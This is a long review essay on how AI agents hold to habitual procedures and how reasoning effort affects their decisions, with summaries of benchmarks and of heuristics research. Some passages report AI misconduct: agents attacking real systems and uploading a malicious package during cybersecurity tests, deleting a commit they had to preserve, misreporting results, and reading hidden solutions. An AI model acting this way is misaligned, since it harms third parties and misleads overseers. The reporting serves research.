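An experimenter could run one model on Li and colleagues' question pairs at several effort settings, without changing the wording. Li and colleagues did not vary the effort setting. The outcome to measure is selectivity, because extra reasoning might only make the model more cautious. In their study, 100 pairs were enough to estimate most changes in selectivity to within about 0.03 to 0.07, so a moderate effect should be detectable.

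Repeating the test with weak and strong cues would show how the model's effort and the cue's prominence interact. If a short distance misleads the model as much at high effort as at low effort, more deliberation isn't correcting the default. If it misleads the model only at low effort, the cue shapes the default and the model keeps that default when it deliberates too little.

The experimenter should also check how the model uses the extra reasoning. Jo's expert prompt made the answers longer without making any of them correct, and a higher effort setting could have the same result. A useful control would have the model use the same number of tokens on something irrelevant, such as comparing pairs of shoes for the walk.

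A further comparison would test whether pressure to be brief during training had shaped the default. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same questions, penalise only one for long reasoning, and then test both with the same reasoning allowance. If the penalised copy was less selective, that pressure would have helped to form the habit, even if neither copy was short of time when it answered.

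## Agents whose usual procedure stops working

Someone who answers the car wash question has all the necessary facts from the start, but an agent working at a computer often has to run a command before it discovers that its procedure no longer works. The only sign may be an error message or an odd result. Singh and colleagues created such situations with a program called AGNI, which finds something a successful agent relied on and changes it.

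### Breaking one assumption

One of their tasks asks an agent to count the lines in a folder of log files that contain the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. The usual solution is a standard search command, which works because the files store their text in the common UTF-8 format. AGNI produced a version in which the same files use UTF-16, which puts extra zero bytes between the letters. A plain search for ERROR then finds no matches but doesn't fail, so the agent sees only a count of zero.

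To make such a version, AGNI first has GPT-5.5 attempt the original task eight times, and drops the task if every attempt fails. GPT-5.5 then reads the attempts and lists the assumptions they relied on, such as where files are, which commands exist, what the system permits and how programs behave. It proposes changes that would make one of these assumptions false, edits the environment and writes an adapted solution. The instructions and the grading standard stay the same, and the agent gets no warning.

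Singh and colleagues checked that the original solution failed and the adapted one worked, and also required GPT-5.5 to succeed in at least one of eight fresh attempts. Finally, AGNI rejected the version if a review found that, in any of those attempts, GPT-5.5 had succeeded without adapting to the change or had tried to trick the grader.

These checks exclude both impossible tasks and harmless changes. The results can't show how often an ordinary software update would break an agent's procedure, because the researchers discarded changes that did no harm. The checks also favour GPT-5.5, since it has solved every remaining task. But the changes affected the other models' usual procedures too. On every task set, each model used the altered part of the environment in at least 90% of its runs.

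### How much success the agents lost

The adaptation gap is the success rate on the original tasks minus the success rate on the changed versions. Singh and colleagues measured it for seven models, with five attempts at each version of each task. Average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on the 140 tasks from Endless Terminals, from 63.6% to 37.6% on the 118 from TB-Lite and from 56.2% to 39.8% on the 87 from Terminal-Bench 2.

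| Model | Endless Terminals, original | Endless Terminals, changed | Gap | Gap, TB-Lite | Gap, Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 21.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 25.5 | 29.3 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 25.3 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 20.8 | 12.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 35.1 | 14.7 |
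| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 31.7 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 22.1 | 14.3 |

A high score on the original tasks did not guarantee a small gap. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored five points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but twelve points lower on the changed ones. Someone choosing between the two using an ordinary benchmark would therefore pick the model that performs worse when tasks change.

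A small gap isn't always a good sign, because a model that fails most of the original tasks has a success rate that can't fall far. Mistral-Large-3 has a gap of only 14.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2, but its success rate fell from 21.1% to 6.9%, so it lost about two thirds of its successes, compared with about a tenth for GPT-5.5.

The average gap also depends on which tasks the researchers chose. They selected the final tasks to vary in difficulty, including in how much harder the change made each one. Comparisons between models are therefore more informative than the average.

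### Noticing, diagnosing and revising

An agent can fail a changed task because it never notices a problem, notices one but doesn't find the cause, or knows the cause but doesn't change its method. Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label every step of the runs on Endless Terminals to see how far each agent got.

| Stage | What counts | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised | The agent treats a result as unexpected | 80.6% | 80.0% |
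| Diagnosed | It identifies the changed condition well enough to respond | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised | It adopts a method that gets past the obstacle and still does the task | 77.5% | 47.1% |

Grok-4.20 fell behind mainly because it often failed to work out what had changed. It repeated a failed method at least once, sometimes with superficial changes, in 40.7% of its runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. After one such retry, its next step was another retry 45% of the time.

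Finding out why the usual procedure failed matters even for agents that stumble on a working method. Grok-4.20 completed the task 64% of the time when it revised its method after a diagnosis, but only 20% of the time without one. Every model showed the same pattern. Part of the gap may reflect the tasks, since some changes are easier both to diagnose and to work around.

Individual runs show how agents get stuck at different points. One task required a login service that the grader could start. GPT-5.5 built the program, checked that the file existed and declared the work finished. It never started the program, so it missed that a changed database setting made it crash. In another task, GPT-OSS-120B had to repair Python's package installer. The cause of the fault was one line in a configuration file, but when the agent saw that installation still failed, it blamed the Python version without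 checking and stopped.

Kimi-2.6 got further but still failed to restore a missing update to a biography on a website. Git, a program that tracks versions of files, had automatically reused an old decision to keep the outdated text and marked the conflict as resolved. Kimi-2.6 read the biography and recognised that the old text was still there, but it accepted that the conflict was resolved.

Stronger models can also fail where weaker ones succeed. In one run of the log-file task, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zero counts as suspicious, inspected the bytes and decoded the files. In another run, GPT-5.5 also treated them as suspicious, but it repeated its searches and concluded that the words weren't there.

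GPT-5.5 designed the changes, took the test and labelled the runs, so its high scores for diagnosis deserve some caution. However, an ordinary program graded success, and GPT-5.5's success rate is close to its revision rate.

### Are the agents saving effort?

In several of these failures, the agents seem to be saving effort. Starting the login service takes one command. The models that adapted well took 1.4 to 2.2 extra turns on average on the changed tasks, while the three weakest took less than one. In 31% of its runs, Mistral-Large-3 finished immediately after a step that had failed or only partly worked. But an agent with no idea what to try next would also stop early, so poor diagnosis may cause short runs rather than result from them.

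Changing the effort setting tests this more directly. Raising effort from low to high increased GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on the changed tasks by 20.4 percentage points, to 61.9%, and GPT-OSS-120B's by 13.1 points, to 35.3%. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, with 74.7%, and fell to 70.8% at high effort.

Much of the benefit was general improvement rather than adaptation to the change. GPT-OSS-120B also gained 9.2 points on the original tasks, so its adaptation gap shrank by only 3.9 points, from 52.8 to 48.9. For GPT-5.4-mini, a little over half of the improvement on changed tasks narrowed the gap. More reasoning helped that model adapt, but at high effort it still lost about a third of its original successes.

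Differences between models were larger than differences between effort settings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, run with reasoning turned off, had the smallest gap on both Endless Terminals and TB-Lite. An agent can still deliberate with reasoning off, by inspecting files or testing a command before relying on it, but the result suggests that knowing what to inspect matters more than how long the model reasons between commands.

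Telling the agents about the change in advance recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, with a range of 59.2% to 82.1% across models. The agents got this information before they had adopted a plan, so they never had to give up a method they had already started. Giving them the same information halfway through a run would show how much harder that is.

### Training on changed environments

Ordinary training can make an agent better at a task but not much better at noticing that the task's surroundings have changed. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 8,000 terminal tasks using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each task several times and learns from the attempts that beat the average. They then replaced half of the tasks with changed versions of the kind AGNI produces. These were versions either of tasks the model didn't otherwise see or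 of tasks it also practised in their original form.

The results below are for Endless Terminals tasks the model had not trained on. The last column is success on the changed tasks divided by success on the originals.

| Training | Original | Changed | Gap | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks, plus predicting the terminal's output | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
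| Half changed, from different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| Half changed, paired with their originals | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |
| Paired, and stating the purpose of each command | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 59% |

Ordinary training widened the gap from 29.2 to 45.8 points, but the model still kept about a fifth of its success when its usual procedure stopped working. Training had not made it more rigid, because the new procedures it learned were just as easy to break as its old ones.

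Practising on changed environments more than doubled success on the changed tasks, with almost no loss on the originals. The larger Qwen3-14B also improved, from 24.6% to 35.5% on changed tasks, and the gap between its success on original and changed tasks narrowed from 40.7 to 31.6 percentage points. The benefit carried over to TB-Lite, but the 8B model's success there rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%, as it can't do most of those tasks even in their original form.

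A method called ECHO did nearly as well without any changed environments. It trains the model both to complete the task and to predict what the terminal will print. An agent that predicts the output can compare its prediction with the real output, much as Langley proposed for underwater vehicles. Singh and colleagues didn't combine ECHO with changed environments, which would be an obvious next step.

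The main training reward depended only on whether the agent completed the task. It included no penalty for thinking, although the researchers capped the number of turns and the length of each response. An agent can therefore acquire fragile procedures even when it isn't penalised for deliberating. Practice in an environment that never changes seems to be enough to produce them.

Labelling each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying helped further, as the last row shows. Rewarding the model for those labels mostly did not help. One reward scheme encouraged it to diagnose failures and try new fixes. The share of failures that the model followed with a supposed diagnosis or revision rose from 31.5% to 88.2%, but more of its commands failed and its success on changed tasks dropped to 25.1%. Another scheme rewarded checking the result, and the model then checked far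 more often but almost never declared the task finished.

### Leaving a better option unused

In the tests above, the old method no longer works. People in Luchins's experiments also used their practised method on problems where it still worked but a shorter one was available, and agents do something similar. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put a complete solution to each task in the agent's environment. On programming and terminal tasks, it was a file called solution.sh in the working folder. In AppWorld, where agents manage simulated email, calendars and payments, it was an extra command whose documentation said it returned the full solution.

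For GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, the results were:

| Test | Runs in which the solution came into view | Runs in which the agent opened or used it | Success without the solution present | Success with it present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% | 37.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98.2% | 17.4% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| AppWorld | 97.5% | 0.5% | 40.5% | 43.1% |

The Terminal-Bench figure comes from a prompt with an instruction to investigate every file the agent discovered. With a plain prompt, the agent opened the solution in 23% of runs. Renaming the file made little difference. On SWE-Bench, the agent used the solution file in only 7% of runs when the file's name identified it as the solution and included an instruction to read it first.

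Engländer and colleagues call the missing ability environmental curiosity, meaning that an agent recognises and investigates something relevant that it wasn't looking for. There was little sign that the agents suspected a trap or thought it would be cheating to look. A language model that read their reasoning after each discovery found no case of suspicion, and a stated preference for working independently in at most 4.9% of the cases where the agent didn't use the solution. In over 96% of these cases on SWE-Bench, the agent never mentioned the solution. Models don't always write down their reasons, so this doesn't completely rule out a trained reluctance to use planted answers.

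The agents could use the solution when something directed them to it. When the file first appeared, a message asking GPT-OSS-120B to reflect on what it had just seen raised use of the solution from 37% to 53%. An instruction to find and run the file raised it to 95%.

On Terminal-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B used the solution in 11% of runs at low reasoning effort and 37% at high. It also saw the solution file more often at high effort, but even among runs where it saw the file, use rose from 18% to 46%. Because the model and tasks stayed the same, this is some of the better evidence that thinking less makes an agent stick to its usual procedure. In AppWorld, however, use stayed below 1% at every effort setting.

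A useful tool can strengthen an agent's default behaviour. When Engländer and colleagues gave agents a dedicated file editor, the agents solved more SWE-Bench tasks but were less likely to use a solution they had seen. The researchers suspect that an agent with an editor starts editing instead of looking around. The habit was still worth having on these tasks, since success went up.

Narrow training had a similar effect. A model trained on AppWorld tasks solved 44.2% of them in one attempt, compared with 34.5% for a model trained on a broader range of terminal tasks. But over ten attempts, the AppWorld-trained model used the planted solution at least once on 26.9% of tasks, compared with 41.5% for the broadly trained model. Three efforts to train agents to pay more attention failed, including one that removed files during a task and later put them back.

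The name would not fit the definition in the position paper *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), which reserves "curiosity" for agents that keep a model of their surroundings, improve it as they act and use it to choose what to do. It argues that current agents only vary how they sample from fixed habits. One of Engländer and colleagues' results is consistent with this, since making the model's choices more random had almost no effect on how often it used the solution.

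### When prices or tools change

An old plan can still work but become needlessly expensive. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated travel planning. To find a suitable hotel, for example, an agent has to identify the user's preferences, search, filter the results and choose. It can use a separate tool for each step or a combined tool that does several steps at once. Every tool has a price, and the agent has to find the cheapest sequence.

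When nothing changed, GPT-5 chose the cheapest sequence in 95.5% of five-step tasks and 74.8% of eight-step tasks. Liu and colleagues then introduced four kinds of disruption partway through the tasks. The agent received a message when a tool stopped working or the user's preferences changed, but not when prices changed or combined tools disappeared.

Price changes did the most damage, cutting GPT-5's rate of perfect sequences by about 20 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by almost 40. In the hardest setting with price changes, GPT-5 was right only 34.9% of the time. A failed tool lowered the two models' rates by only about 5 to 10 points, although it altered the best sequence more than a price change did. Liu and colleagues conclude that an unannounced change is harder because the agent has to detect it first. That fits these results, but combined tools also disappeared without warning,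 and this had no consistent effect, perhaps because it left fewer sequences to compare.

The score is strict, since an agent that books the right hotel by a slightly more expensive route gets no credit. The models are also more than a year old. The costs in CostBench are the prices of tools. An agent that kept to an outdated sequence paid more for its tools, but the experiment didn't vary how much effort it would take to reconsider.

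### Games without an established routine

In ARC-AGI-3, agents have no established procedure to follow. The benchmark is a set of abstract games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting (Chollet, 2026). People can solve all of the games, but the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. The same model completed about three quarters of the changed Endless Terminals tasks. Repairing one broken step in a familiar kind of work is evidently much easier than building a procedure from nothing. The models in that analysis also sometimes formed a wrong idea about a game and failed to abandon it, so an agent can get stuck on a routine it developed only minutes earlier.

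Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored up to 62.7% with the standard test program and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapted program.

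With the standard program, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted program also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already credited these two features with tripling the score of GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6 Astra they mattered more than the effort setting:

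| Effort | Standard program | Cost | Adapted program | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

An agent that loses its earlier reasoning has to work things out again, and extra effort partly makes up for the loss. When the agent keeps its reasoning, even the lowest effort setting is almost enough. Maximum effort was also the cheapest setting with both programs, probably because a model that has worked out a game wastes fewer moves. At that setting, with the adapted program, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of the levels it completed.

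In a separate setup that let it run its own code, GPT-6 Astra wrote small programs for each game. For one maze game, these included a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. A check like this would expose a changed log format or a moved file. The score doesn't show whether the model would make such checks in familiar work, where it has a trusted procedure and no reason to expect surprises. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals. A closer test would let an agent master a game and then change one rule without telling it.

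### Treating real systems as a simulation

Agents can also examine evidence of a change at length and still carry on as before. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated while it uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Other copies of the model, shown single pieces of the same evidence without the history, were much more likely to judge them real. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but almost never questioned whether it was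 allowed to attack it. The assessment is good evidence that agents can hold on to a starting assumption, or at least keep acting on it, despite strong signs that it is false, but poor evidence that they do so to save effort. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Mythos 5 mostly continued its attack even when researchers edited the record to make the danger clearer, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and a reckless pursuit of the task, and found no single root cause in training. Opus 4.7 might have skipped a check that required little effort, but nobody tested whether the effort of checking affected its behaviour.

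## When more thinking makes decisions worse

According to the theory of metareasoning, an agent should limit its thinking because thinking uses up time, money or attention. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that even if information and computation used up none of these, using more would often make a judgement less accurate beyond a certain point. In such cases, even an agent with unlimited time would do better to follow a simple rule.

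One main example is a rule called take-the-best, which people can use to judge, for instance, which of two cities is larger. They check clues one at a time, such as whether each city has a team in the top football league, starting with the clue that has been right most often. As soon as a clue favours one city, they choose that city and ignore the remaining clues.

Across 20 sets of data, take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues, while multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues, used 7.7. Regression was a better fit for the cases it had learned from, but take-the-best was more accurate on new ones. Gigerenzer and Brighton also cite experiments in which expert golfers putted better when limited to three seconds than when they could take as long as they liked, though novices did not.

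### Bias, variance and noise

Their explanation relies on a standard result in statistics:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far off a method's predictions are on average, across all the samples of data it might have learned from. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the variation that no method can predict. A flexible method has little bias because it can fit almost any pattern. But when it has little data, it also fits the random variation in its sample, so its variance is high.

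Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this by fitting curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. More complex curves always fitted the sampled days better, but a fairly simple curve, a degree-4 polynomial, gave the best predictions for other days.

Suppose the delivery robot must predict how many minutes its route will take, so that people can come to the door in time. Its designer gave it a fixed rule that divides the distance by a typical speed. The rule's predictions are 2 minutes too short on average. They also have a variance of 1, because the designer estimated the speed from a few test drives. The rule's expected squared error is therefore 2² + 1 = 5, leaving out the noise, which is the same for any method.

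The robot could instead average the times of its own trips. This average is unbiased, but individual trip times have a variance of 100, so the error after *n* trips is 100/*n*, which is 20 after 5 trips and 2 after 50. The two methods are equally good at *n* = 20. Before then, the robot does better with the biased rule, even if calculating the average takes no effort.

Now suppose construction slows the route by 4 minutes. The rule is then off by 6 minutes, and its error rises to 6² + 1 = 37. Averaging does better once the robot has timed three trips, when the average's error is about 33.

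Only trips made since the works began count towards those three. A robot that hasn't noticed the change will keep averaging in its old trips. After 100 old trips and 10 new ones, its prediction is still about 3.6 minutes too short and its error is about 14, compared with 10 if it had used only the new ones.

A change can also favour the rule. If the university moves the robot to another campus where the rule is still off by only 2 minutes, the robot's old timings are useless and the rule is better again until *n* = 20. A new situation therefore favours a simple rule when past experience no longer applies but the rule's assumptions still hold. If those assumptions fail, it favours a flexible method, provided the agent can collect new data before a mistake does too much harm.

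Gigerenzer and Brighton call this match between a rule and its environment ecological rationality. They expect simple rules to do well when observations are few or noisy, but show that they sometimes don't. In two artificial environments, they compared take-the-best with a more demanding version that accounts for how the clues depend on each other. Take-the-best had no bias in either environment, but it did better than the other version in one and worse in the other because of differences in variance.

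The argument applies to only some kinds of deliberation. A robot that compares two roads on an accurate map isn't estimating anything from scarce data, so comparing them for longer doesn't increase variance. *Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011) challenges the evidence that most people use such rules, but whether people use them is a separate question from whether they are accurate.

### Dividing money equally

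In 1952, the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how an investor should divide money among assets to get the best balance of return and risk. To apply his method, investors have to use past prices to estimate each asset's expected return and how the returns vary together. A much simpler rule, 1/N, divides the money equally among N assets. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, Markowitz used 1/N for his own retirement savings.

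*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 1/N with 14 optimising models on seven datasets, including ones for US industry sectors and national stock markets. In the main tests, each model chose a new portfolio every month using data from the previous 120 months. None of the models consistently earned a higher risk-adjusted return than 1/N or consistently needed less trading.

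A draft of the study, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, gives monthly Sharpe ratios, which divide the return above the risk-free rate by its variability. For Markowitz's original method, they include:

| Data | Optimised with hindsight | Optimised from past data | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industry sectors | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| National stock markets | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
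| US shares grouped by size and value | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

With perfect estimates, optimising would have been far better than equal shares. With realistic estimates, it was worse in all three cases.

A small error in the estimates can have a very large effect. In an example from the draft, two assets both return 8% a year on average, with a volatility of 20% and a correlation of 0.99. The best choice is to put half the money in each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return as 9%, the formula puts 635% of the money into it by betting 535% against the other. The actual expected return is still 8%, but the volatility rises from 20% to about 26%.

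DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that Markowitz's method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat an equal split across 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50 assets. They stress that they are proposing the equal split, or 1/N, as a benchmark, not recommending it to investors.

In *It's All in the Timing*, Kirby and Ostdiek (2012) attribute much of equal weighting's strong showing to the research design, which they say focused on portfolios with high estimation risk and extreme turnover. In their analysis, optimised portfolios often beat equally weighted ones, though trading costs could cancel out the advantage. In *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the original study with data up to 2023. More strategies beat equal weighting than before, but none did so consistently. Markowitz's method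 had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 on stocks grouped by size and value, compared with 0.19 for equal weighting, but on stocks grouped by industry it had only 0.06, compared with 0.22 for equal weighting.

*Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* (Yuan and Zhou, 2024) shows that dividing money equally among N assets approaches the best possible portfolio as N grows, if a single common factor drives returns and investors can diversify away the other risks. When N is small, investors can do better by combining the equal split with an optimised portfolio.

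According to *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), when forecasts are combined, equal weights give the lowest variance if each forecast's errors have the same total covariance with the errors of the whole set. An investor can check this condition. For 13 forecasts of US share returns, it roughly held one month ahead, and a blend of equal and optimised weights beat either alone. At 12 and 24 months, optimised weights did best. An agent could use a test like this to decide when to leave its default, although the test also relies on past data.

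### Planning through a wrong model

The investor's formula works like a planner with a slightly wrong model of the world. It searches for the portfolio with the highest estimated value, so it tends to find the one whose value it overestimates most.

Considering more options can make an agent's decision worse. Suppose a robot's usual route takes 18 minutes and every alternative takes 20. Its estimates for the alternatives are right on average, but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. If it considers one alternative, there is a 25% chance that it estimates less than 18 minutes and wrongly switches. If it considers ten, that chance rises to about 95%. The robot would switch less often if it allowed for these errors by moving each estimate towards 20 before comparing routes.

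The planner in Labiosa and Hanna's experiments avoided this problem because its model was correct. Real agents can also have a wrong model of what counts as success, and extra checking against that model doesn't help. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a terminal task in which GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest effort, reported that its result met a numerical limit. The grading program rejected that result but accepted the low-effort one. In another task, GLM-5.2 passed at lower effort, but at maximum effort it rewrote a project's history and removed a commit, or saved version, that it was supposed to preserve.

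### Following irrelevant details

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which language models do worse when they reason for longer. In one, a model is told that it has an apple and an orange, given irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits it has. With little or no reasoning, almost every answer was correct, but Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. It often considered the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

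The researchers varied the length of reasoning either by telling the model how much to reason or by having it answer each question five times and comparing its shorter answers with its longer ones. Opus 4 got worse with longer reasoning in both tests. On questions with five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%, but only in the comparison of its own shorter and longer answers. That comparison is weaker evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, because a model may write more on questions it was already likely to get wrong.

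Deliberation can itself follow a routine. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. In one, two people in a room probably share a birthday, and the model has to say how many rooms there are. Models treated it as the birthday paradox and began a complicated calculation, although the answer is one. Adding irrelevant statements made OpenAI's o3 more accurate, apparently because they disguised the puzzle. This is similar to the Einstellung effect, except that the familiar method here requires more thinking than the correct one.

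In a third task, models predicted students' grades from information about their lives. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. When Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. Showing it the details and grades of 8 or 16 other students largely fixed the problem.

Longer reasoning did not always reduce accuracy. On the version of the fruit task that contained irrelevant computer code instead of probabilities, o3 became more accurate when told to reason for longer. Accuracy also did not decline on standard arithmetic tests, even one with irrelevant details. The experiments show that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, but they do not establish how often it does.

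*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with more varied tasks, though also with models from 2025. Adding a misleading passage that resembled the question lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0. When distracting material was present, accuracy fell as models used more reasoning tokens. Tools improved the models' results on clean tasks but worsened their results on tasks with distracting material, partly because the agents relied on whatever the tools returned.

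### Effort settings on newer models

More recent models still sometimes do worse at higher effort, as Kimi-2.6 did on the changed terminal tasks. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's effort from "high" to "extra high" on 89 terminal tasks, it solved five new ones but failed eight it had solved before. However, they ran the agent only once at each setting, and in a further test with four runs, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance.

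Higher effort can also improve a score for reasons other than better thinking. On one programming benchmark, the official solution was hidden in the project's history. Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high effort. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol's success rate at extra high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

The effect of effort varies between models and between similar tasks. *CaveBench* (2026) tests reasoning about physical devices from images. Moving from low to high effort raised Sol's score from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. Sol improved from 40% to 100% on questions about driven pendulums but fell from 70% to 50% on questions about stress patterns in a loaded material. There were only ten cases of each type.

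Extra thinking sometimes has little effect because the task is hard for some other reason. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), models had to extract details from pictures. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning setting from none to extra high made each question almost a hundred times as expensive, but accuracy rose only from 2.4% to 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 didn't improve at all with 31 times the spending.

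On other tasks, more reasoning helps. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on long chains of statements about which items are in front of or behind others. With 1,024 items, the model was still almost perfect at medium and high effort, but at low effort it treated two equivalent wordings consistently only 78.0% of the time.

Useless thinking is much more common than harmful thinking. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured six smaller models and found that, on average, 64.3% of their thinking tokens came after accuracy had peaked. Most later steps left accuracy unchanged, and more surplus thinking didn't necessarily mean a larger loss of accuracy.

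Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, proposes that longer reasoning hurts when an agent can't tell how reliable its evidence is. In that case, each further consideration can make the agent more confident without making it more accurate. Bogdan proved that, under certain assumptions, the best policy is then to stop after a few strong clues, and in some cases this policy leads to the same choices as the take-the-best heuristic.

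Bogdan gave seven models 45 questions and varied how much they could reason, from not at all to without limit. Some questions had definite answers, while others were open-ended dilemmas or forecasts of one-off events. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on the dilemmas and forecasts by an estimated 17.3 percentage points, but did not lower it on the questions with definite answers. The result was clearest in the more capable open-weight models. The two frontier models showed only a tendency in the same direction, and the two weakest models showed no effect or the opposite one. Accuracy on the open-ended dilemmas is also difficult to score because it is hard to define a correct answer.

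### Acting too late

A decision can be right when an agent starts thinking and wrong by the time it acts, as with the vanishing holes in Tileworld.

Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a rule for catching a ball that avoids this problem. If the ball is already high in the air, the player looks at it, starts running and adjusts speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant. This leads the player to where the ball will land, with no need to calculate its speed, its spin or the wind. If a gust changes the ball's path, the player is still watching and can adjust, whereas someone who had calculated the landing point at the start would have to calculate it again.

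Even this rule fails in some situations. If the ball has only just left the bat, the player should instead keep the ball's image rising at a constant rate.

Language-model agents can also keep reasoning when they should be gathering information. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Cuadron and colleagues in which agents doing software work tended to simulate the results of actions instead of trying them. This led some to stall and others to give up early. Running a command would have given them new information, while further simulation drew only on what they already believed.

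### Too much thinking or badly aimed thinking?

One could argue that these agents reasoned badly rather than too much. The student grades task supports this, since a few examples kept Opus 4 focused on study hours however long it reasoned. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports a similar improvement through training. Models that answer questions about sound had done worse with longer reasoning, or shown no clear gain. After training that also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, longer reasoning helped, even without a penalty for length.

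The effect of extra reasoning also depends on its content. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) studied models compressed to use less memory. Discouraging 50 words that express hesitation, such as "wait" and "perhaps", shortened the models' reasoning by 12% to 23% without lowering accuracy. Discouraging a set of words that compression had barely affected made the models less accurate.

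The robot's travel times also fit the reply, because the robot does best when it uses its data cautiously instead of ignoring it. After 20 trips, the rule and the average each have an error of 5. A prediction halfway between them has a bias of 1 and a variance of 1.5, so its error is 2.5.

But the robot has to know roughly how biased its rule is to choose that mixture well, and a hidden change can alter that bias. An agent that can't tell whether its thinking is well aimed may do better to think less, even if a wiser agent would gain from thinking more. The reply also can't be tested if every failure counts as bad aim, so its defenders need to specify in advance what better thinking would be.

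Researchers could then keep the amount of thinking fixed and change what the model thinks about. On the fruit question, a model could use its usual number of tokens but start by listing the details that the answer depends on. If accuracy stayed near 100% at every length, the original decline came from thinking about the wrong details. If accuracy still fell as the reasoning grew longer, length would be a more likely cause.

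For a planner, the equivalent test is to correct its model and let it search as many options as before. If searching ten routes now works better than searching one, the wrong model caused the earlier failure. For an agent that acts too late, an experimenter could pause the environment while it thinks. If the agent then succeeds with the same reasoning, the reasoning was sound but took too long.

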